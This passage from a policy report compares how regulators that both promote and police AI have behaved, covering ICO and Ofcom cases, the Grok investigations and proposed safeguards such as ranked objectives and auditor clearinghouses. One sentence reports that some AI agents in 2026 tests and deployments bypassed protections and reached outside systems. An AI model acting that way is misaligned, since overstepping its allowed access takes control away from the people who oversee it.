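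The ICO kept pursuing the Clearview case during the growth campaign, when it could have retreated quietly by dropping its appeal. A tribunal had overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The ICO appealed, and in October 2025 a higher tribunal agreed with it that British data protection law could apply to Clearview.

The ICO now deals with the largest developers mainly through supervision. It published an AI and biometrics strategy in June 2025 and chose 11 foundation model developers to examine, based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. By October 2026, ten of them had changed how they handle personal data or promised to, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). The ten include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's DeepSeek.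 They agreed to explain more clearly how they use people's data, make it easier to exercise data rights, and check their own safeguards more thoroughly.

The value of these promises is hard to judge because the total combines finished changes with commitments that the ICO is still monitoring. Some of the ICO's informal work has had a practical effect. The ICO's *Millions of UK AI users* (2026), about its dealings with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, reports as one of the benefits that some data processing stopped until the organisations could meet their legal obligations. Such a pause can cost a developer more than a modest fine, but a count of penalties would not include it.

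The ICO also says that the way companies train models still makes it difficult for them to comply with data protection law, and it is raising the problem with the government. One could call this timid, since the ICO could order one company to stop and let the courts decide, or realistic, since such an order would leave that company's competitors free to carry on. The ICO is still willing to fine companies in general, and in October 2025 it fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a data breach. But it had never fined a foundation model developer before 2025 either, so its record doesn't show a change of approach towards them.

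In 2026 the ICO also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute about tests and deployments of AI agents, some of which had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. The regulator's willingness to question the government's own testing laboratory is a mildly encouraging sign of independence.

### The missing code and the promised experiments

In the same 2025 strategy, the ICO promised a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 turned this promise into a legal duty, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026). The law firm expected the code before the end of the year. Once the code is finished, courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, as will the ICO in enforcement, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026).

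The code will probably be late. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO was collecting evidence for the code until 20 November, on subjects such as the security of AI agents and who is legally responsible for the data they use (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

This delay hurts companies as well as the public. Companies want the code because it will tell them what the law requires, and people harmed by an automated decision could rely on it in court. In January 2026 two ministers asked the ICO for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", and the ICO (2026) put the code near the top of its reply in May. In this case, a request meant to promote growth led the regulator to promise more protection, but the code is still unfinished.

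The ICO's proposed experimentation regime is more of a risk. In the government's March 2025 action plan, the ICO proposed to exempt companies from particular data protection requirements for a limited time, under strict controls, while they tested new ideas. The ICO's existing sandbox, running since 2019, cannot suspend the law, so the new regime would need legislation. It does not appear to have started by early December 2026. Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* points out that the ICO had also stopped mentioning an "amended enforcement approach" among its growth plans, and raises the possibility that plans to change the law may have replaced it. If so, any softening would come through legislation rather than the ICO's casework.

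### Which chatbots Ofcom can regulate

Ofcom's record on AI is short because its main powers are new. Companies' duties on illegal content under the Online Safety Act took effect in March 2025, and their duties to protect children followed in July. Parliament wrote the Act mostly with social networks and search engines in mind, so whether it covers a chatbot depends on how the chatbot works, as Ofcom (2026) explained in February.

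| What the chatbot does | What Ofcom can enforce |
|---|---|
| Talks to one person without searching the internet | Nothing, unless it can produce pornography |
| Searches several websites or databases | Duties on illegal and harmful content in search results |
| Lets users share what it produces with each other | Duties on illegal and harmful content that users share |
| Can produce pornography | Age checks |

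If someone used a chatbot in private to make an illegal sexual image of a real person, Ofcom therefore could not act against the chatbot company for the image's creation. It could investigate a social network if that person posted the image there. This gap did not result from an innovation mandate, and Ofcom could not have closed it through stricter enforcement. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) reported that month that the government planned to close it.

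In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for having no proper age checks on its "nudification" site, which used AI to undress people in photographs. The investigation took about six months.

### The Grok investigations

In early January 2026, people on the social network X used the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to make and share sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

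| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 January | Ofcom opened its investigation of X |
| 15 January | Ofcom noted X's statement that it had stopped Grok's account from creating intimate images of people |
| 3 February | The ICO opened investigations of X and xAI; Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service |
| February and March | Ofcom planned tests of X and Grok from its own accounts |
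| 5 April | Ofcom's exemption from the growth duty in online safety cases ended |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content |
| 2 December | The investigation was still open |

Ofcom is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risk of illegal images spreading on its network and removed them quickly. The ICO (2026) is examining how X and xAI used personal data, including whether they built in safeguards against such images. It can therefore examine how xAI developed Grok, which Ofcom can't do in this case. Cooperation between the two regulators partly fills the gap in the Act, but it depends on both choosing to intervene. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that no single body coordinates AI regulation, so some people harmed by AI may get no redress.

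Ofcom's October change most needs explaining because it came after the growth duty had begun to apply. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), officials had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to restrict. X fixed the fault when they raised it. Ofcom then stopped investigating whether X had met its child-protection duties, making no finding but keeping the right to return to them.

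X may therefore escape a penalty for a fault that Ofcom discovered. But children got the protection sooner than they would have through a fine, and the fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok that started the case. It is also normal for a regulator to narrow a case to its main subject when it wants to finish it. Ofcom's explanation doesn't mention growth, though officials might not have mentioned it there even if they had considered it.

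Ofcom kept enforcing the Act after the duty applied. In early September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000, including £30,000 for not answering a request for information. Days later Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes. In at least the duty's first eight months, there has been no sudden drop in enforcement that would suggest the duty is harmful.

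Liz Kendall, the technology secretary at the time, publicly pressed Ofcom in January to move quickly against X. By May, political pressure for a tougher line on online safety was growing, according to *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026). The government wanted regulators to support growth, but it also wanted X punished, so Ofcom's firmness with X reveals little about how it would treat a company that ministers liked.

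By early December neither regulator had announced a finding or a fine. Ofcom can fine X up to the greater of £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, but it must first issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in *Oral evidence* (2026) that Ofcom was in court that week with two lawyers against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X, and that it would not take "stupid" risks on important legal cases. Whatever their mandate, regulators have good reason to move slowly if they expect to defend every step in court.

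### Why the number of cases is misleading

The table counts the main public cases against companies over AI, leaving out the ICO's biometric cases and the CMA's work on search.

| Year | CMA partnership reviews | ICO cases on generative AI | Ofcom cases on AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 opened | 1 opened (Snap) | None; duties not yet in force |
| 2024 | 4 opened, 4 closed | 1 closed without a penalty | None; duties not yet in force |
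| 2025 | 1 closed | None | 1 opened and fined (Itai Tech) |
| 2026, to early December | None | 2 opened (X and xAI) | At least 1 opened (X) |

The CMA opened its partnership cases in response to a wave of deals, and it has since imposed rules on Google that do not appear in the table. Ofcom had no duties to enforce before 2025, so its total could only rise from zero. The table alone therefore does not show that the CMA gave up after 2024 or that Ofcom became stricter.

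The numbers are also too small to show a change in attitude. Suppose the ICO opens an average of one case a year against generative AI companies, and its strictness never changes. If the cases arrive at random, it still has a 37 per cent chance of opening none in a given year and a 14 per cent chance of opening none for two years in a row. A year without cases, such as 2025, is therefore weak evidence that its attitude has changed.

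Deciding what belongs to a case can also be difficult. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the Grok investigation includes X's May 2026 promises on hate and terrorist content. Ofcom says those promises are separate, so counting them as a result of the Grok case would be wrong.

Ofcom fined the operator of a nudification site, while the ICO negotiated with ten of the world's largest developers. Judged by penalties alone, the regulators seem toughest on small companies. This could be because officials are afraid to confront companies that ministers want to attract, or because large companies change their products when a regulator contacts them and obscure websites ignore it. The ICO's investigation of xAI is a better test of these explanations than either of those cases, because it concerns a large developer and has gone beyond supervision.

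The most important cases for this question may be complaints about AI companies that officials decided not to pursue. These complaints produce no case page, and asking the regulator may not reveal much either. In *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, its response to a freedom of information request, Ofcom confirmed that it had issued no penalty for failing to complete a risk assessment, but withheld other information that it held. The three regulators' case pages don't show how many AI complaints officials turned down, or whether that number rose after ministers started asking about growth.

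## Ways to separate or rank the two roles

Outsiders rarely see the complaints that a regulator decided not to pursue, so they will often miss favouritism. Governments that want both protection and promotion therefore have a reason to build in safeguards from the start. The table lists five such safeguards.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Where governments have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
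| Separate agencies | Promotion crowds out protection | Two sets of experts, each knowing less | US nuclear power since 1974; US offshore drilling until 2026 |
| Separate units with an information barrier | Officials investigate a product they helped to design | Investigators lose what the advisers learned | European Central Bank since 2014 |
| Ranked objectives | Officials don't know which task wins in a conflict | Some growth is lost in close cases | UK financial regulators since 2023 |
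| Guaranteed right to publish | Politicians or companies bury a finding | Companies may share less, and attackers may learn more | US National Transportation Safety Board |
| Protected funding and fixed terms | Politicians punish a body through its budget or its head | A badly run body is harder to correct | US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau since 2010 |

### Separate agencies and internal barriers

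The earlier model of two kinds of effort gives a rough idea of when splitting an agency helps. An agency with only the protective task puts in 0.40 units of effort, the same as its reward for protection. A combined agency with a strong reward for promotion puts 0.13 units into protection when the tasks compete and 0.93 when they help each other. Splitting the agency therefore triples protective effort in the first case and cuts it by more than half in the second.

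Governments could separate only the innovation work that conflicts with oversight. Advice on how to obey the law could stay with the regulator, since it helps inspectors as well as firms. Investment deals and access to public supercomputers could go to another body, because they give officials a stake in a company's success and little information about its risks.

An information barrier is a milder option. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates and has also supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014. It might keep rates low to help a weak bank, or overlook the weakness to avoid disturbing its monetary policy. EU law therefore requires separate staff and reporting lines for the two tasks, and the ECB restricts the confidential information that passes between them. But its Governing Council is in charge of both. A barrier inside the AI Office would have the same limit,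 because Virkkunen is responsible for both promotion and enforcement.

For the debt chatbot that went through the office's sandbox, a barrier between advisers and investigators would still mean that investigators didn't have to judge their own advice, but they wouldn't know what the advisers had learned. The office could let investigators read the advisers' files, but companies would then tell the advisers less.

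### Putting protection first in law

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 ranks the two tasks. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, keep protection as their main objective, but must also advance growth and international competitiveness as far as reasonably possible, subject to aligning with relevant international standards. If two rules would protect people equally well, the regulator should choose the one that is better for growth, but it may not accept a less safe bank for the sake of growth. The Act refers to growth in the medium to long term, so a lending boom that ends in bank rescues would not count.

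Ranking the two roles requires no new staff, and similar wording would fit some AI laws. Article 57 of the AI Act requires officials to use their discretion over sandbox tests with the aim of supporting innovation. A ranked version would require them to stop a test if they could not rule out serious harm, and otherwise to support innovation. One sentence in Britain's Regulating for Growth Bill could likewise give core duties priority in a conflict.

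However, a ranking works only if officials notice that the two roles conflict. It does not determine how many people a manager assigns to each task, and a sandbox with weekly meetings can take up most of a team's time without anyone making a decision that breaks the ranking. A ranking also matters less for a testing institute, which gives no orders and whose conflicts are mostly about what to test and what to publish.

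### A duty to publish and a secure job

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, is a useful model for a testing institute because it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It began inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully independent in the 1970s. It works closely with manufacturers and airlines, which supply experts to its investigations. It publishes its findings and recommendations, and the department must respond within 90 days to any recommendation addressed to it. Unlike the AI institutes, it can legally demand evidence, so a manufacturer that dislikes one report cannot withhold evidence from the next investigation.

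A similar rule for AI could require an institute to publish a summary of its tests on each model within, say, 90 days of the model's release. The institute could leave out details that would help an attacker, but it would have to say that it had. The deadline would apply whether the results were good or bad, so a minister could not single out one summary to block. The main risk is that companies would stop sharing models voluntarily. A legal right of access to the models would remove that risk, as would a similar rule in every country that tests models.

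Fixed terms, which are meant to let the head of a body publish bad news without losing the job, have lately offered less protection than they seem to. The CMA's chair left less than halfway through his term, and in May 2025 President Trump dismissed the safety board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term ended.

American courts have also become less protective of agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) lists two Supreme Court decisions as new constraints on agencies' independence and expertise. *Loper Bright* ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* arose after Trump dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission. If a president can remove an agency's head at will, a written duty to publish may be more useful than a fixed term, because the duty binds whoever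 holds the job.

### The House bill on the US centre

A bill to establish the US centre in law contains few of these safeguards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act, introduced on 18 June 2026. The House science committee advanced it by 29 votes to 0 a week later, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*. The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the most the centre could receive in 2026. Congress would still have to provide the money in its regular spending laws.

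Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called $20 million for the centre "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million. He withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed, and he expected a better estimate by the time the bill was ready for the full House. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the committee's chairman thought the figure should perhaps be even higher, but he did not want it to endanger the bill. The centre evidently had broad support without broad agreement on its funding.

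The next table summarises the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that Obernolte offered to the House Science Committee.

| Question | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| Which task comes first? | No ranking: the centre measures risks, helps exchange information about them and supports US leadership in AI |
| Who chooses the director? | The commerce secretary, through the head of NIST; no fixed term |
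| Can it make companies submit models? | No; agreements are voluntary, and it gets no regulatory power |
| Must it publish its evaluations? | No; the director may publish them |
| What about information from companies? | Public only with the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government may use it to regulate the related activity |
| How many specially paid experts can it hire? | 15, outside normal civil service pay rules |
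| How long does it last? | Five years from enactment |

The bill would put the centre's promotional role, which now rests on a mission statement, into statute alongside its protective role. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft dated 16 June, directed the centre to "ensure" American leadership, but the committee softened the later text, which directs it to support activities towards that end. The draft also required the centre to consult AI developers and then publish its standards and guidelines. The later version dropped both requirements.

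The permission to publish would have made little difference in June 2026, when the White House told the centre to pause its reports. The director could have cited it in reply, but would have depended on the administration to keep the job. Senator Budd could still only have asked for the reports. Requiring the centre to publish a short public summary, by replacing "may" with "shall", would change much more.

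The case for the rule on company information is stronger. A developer can admit a weakness to the centre without handing evidence to a regulator, so it has less reason to refuse a test. But suppose the centre's staff find that a model gives good instructions for making a nerve agent, and the company releases the model anyway. A state regulator could not use information the company had supplied to the centre, and it is unclear whether that would include the centre's own test results. If it does, the centre's staff could know about a danger that no American regulator could act on.

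One provision would let the centre's director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, so a commerce secretary worried about exports could not easily hold them back. The committee also added mostly protective work, including standards for AI agents and the study of AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Its members withdrew an amendment on child safety assessments and another that would have lifted the limit of 15 experts.

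The bill has not become law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the AI bills that committees approved that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, and the tracker in AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action after the committee's vote. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

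Obernolte also has a broader discussion draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. The commerce secretary would again choose the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The centre would certify private auditors, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one, Cybersecurity Dive explains. In July, House members introduced a separate bill that includes the draft's audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

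### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. To address this, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, proposed an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse in September 2026. It would be a federal body that acts as an intermediary between developers and the firms that audit them.

Auditing firms would first have to meet industry-wide minimum standards to be accredited. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to finance the system. The clearinghouse would assign an accredited firm to each of these developers, and the government would oversee the auditors directly. The Federation of American Scientists compares this with financial auditing, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the firms that audit public companies.

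An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat supports assigning auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator, which had let factories choose and pay their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The regulator made these changes together, so assignment alone may not explain all of the improvement. Measuring smoke is also much easier than deciding whether an AI model is safe.

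Politics may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of evidence. In 2010, after credit rating agencies chosen by banks had given top grades to bad mortgage products, the US Senate voted to have a board assign the agencies instead. The final law required a study first, and the regulator never set up the system.

The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the clearinghouse proposal. If five developers each paid $10 million a year and one left after a harsh audit, the clearinghouse would lose a fifth of its income, a larger share than Washington Mutual ever contributed to its regulator's income. A compulsory fee would solve this but would need more support in Congress. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, also favours an opt-in scheme. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which companies take part to earn a "trusted signal" and legal clarity, while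 licensed verifiers compete. Competition could improve the verifiers' methods, but it could also reward the most lenient ones if companies choose among them.

A federal clearinghouse would be open to the same political pressure as other federal bodies, but politicians would have less to influence if it assigned auditors by lottery and accredited them against published standards. The testers would also work outside government, so a White House instruction could not stop their work as easily as it stopped the US centre's reports.

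### South Korea and Japan combine the roles

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the science ministry both roles. The minister must arrange for an AI Policy Center and an AI Safety Institute (Stimson Center, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). The center develops the country's AI industry (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026), and the institute evaluates safety. The law also covers research funding, training, help for start-ups and support for expansion abroad (Asia News Network, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

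The ministry can inspect companies and order them to correct violations. It can fine those that disobey an order, refuse an inspection or fail to appoint a required local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, according to Kabar's *S. Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law*. Annual revenue of 1 trillion won is one of the thresholds for requiring a foreign company to appoint a representative. For a company with that revenue, the maximum Korean fine is 0.003 per cent of revenue, and a fine of 3 per cent under the EU's AI Act would be a thousand times as large.

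The ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation" and is deferring both investigations and these fines for at least a year except in exceptional cases, the International Trade Administration reports. Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* adds that the ministry planned a task force from February 2026 to consider revising the law. The deferral looks like a ministry putting promotion of the industry ahead of enforcement, though grace periods are common for new laws, and companies had some reason to ask for time because the Stimson Center judged the government's preparations insufficient. The ministry's first decisions after the grace period will be much better evidence.

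Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 puts promotion first, even in its name, and has no fines. The prime minister chairs a headquarters of all cabinet ministers that draws up the national AI plan. If AI harms people's rights, the government can study the case and give the company guidance or advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate but face no penalty under the Act for refusing. Other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply to AI with their own penalties. Because the Act provides for almost no enforcement, Japan is a poor test of the critics' theory that a dual mandate weakens enforcement.

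### What a pure safety body could lose

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how a separate AI safety agency could be weakened after its creation. Congress set up the bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis, to take over consumer protection from banking regulators that had focused mostly on banks' finances. The bureau was funded through the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations from Congress, and its director had a five-year term and could not be dismissed at will by the president. The Supreme Court removed that protection against dismissal in 2020. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head told staff to stop most of their work, and in July Congress cut the limit on its funding by almost half.

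The bureau had a clear protective mission and several of the safeguards in the table, but these did not save it from a hostile government. By then it had already won billions of dollars for consumers, and many Republicans had opposed it from the beginning. An agency that also promoted banking might have kept more political support by doing less for consumers.

The US centre took the other route. MeriTalk notes that it survived the change of president with a new name and mission. A bipartisan committee later voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law for five years. Proposals for a separate regulator face more resistance. In its March 2026 policy framework, the White House prefers existing agencies to a new AI regulator, according to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026).

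In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes the department's purpose as "to police the industry". The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence, so it is weak evidence of how much support a separate regulator would have without those measures.

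A separate body could also find it harder to hire engineers without an innovation role to attract them. Two agencies would each need secure computers, staff to run them, and people who can test the most advanced models. A government could reduce the cost by letting the agencies share a laboratory, but they would then have to agree on whose tests to run first.

The model gives a rough limit on how much support a new body can lose. If the tasks compete as strongly as in the earlier example, a split improves protection unless the reward for protection then falls by more than two-thirds, from 0.40 to below 0.13. That is a wide margin for a regulator with legal powers. The margin is much smaller for a testing institute, because a few companies can end its work on unreleased models by refusing to share them. A government that wants to remove promotion from such an institute's role should first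 give it a legal right to test models.
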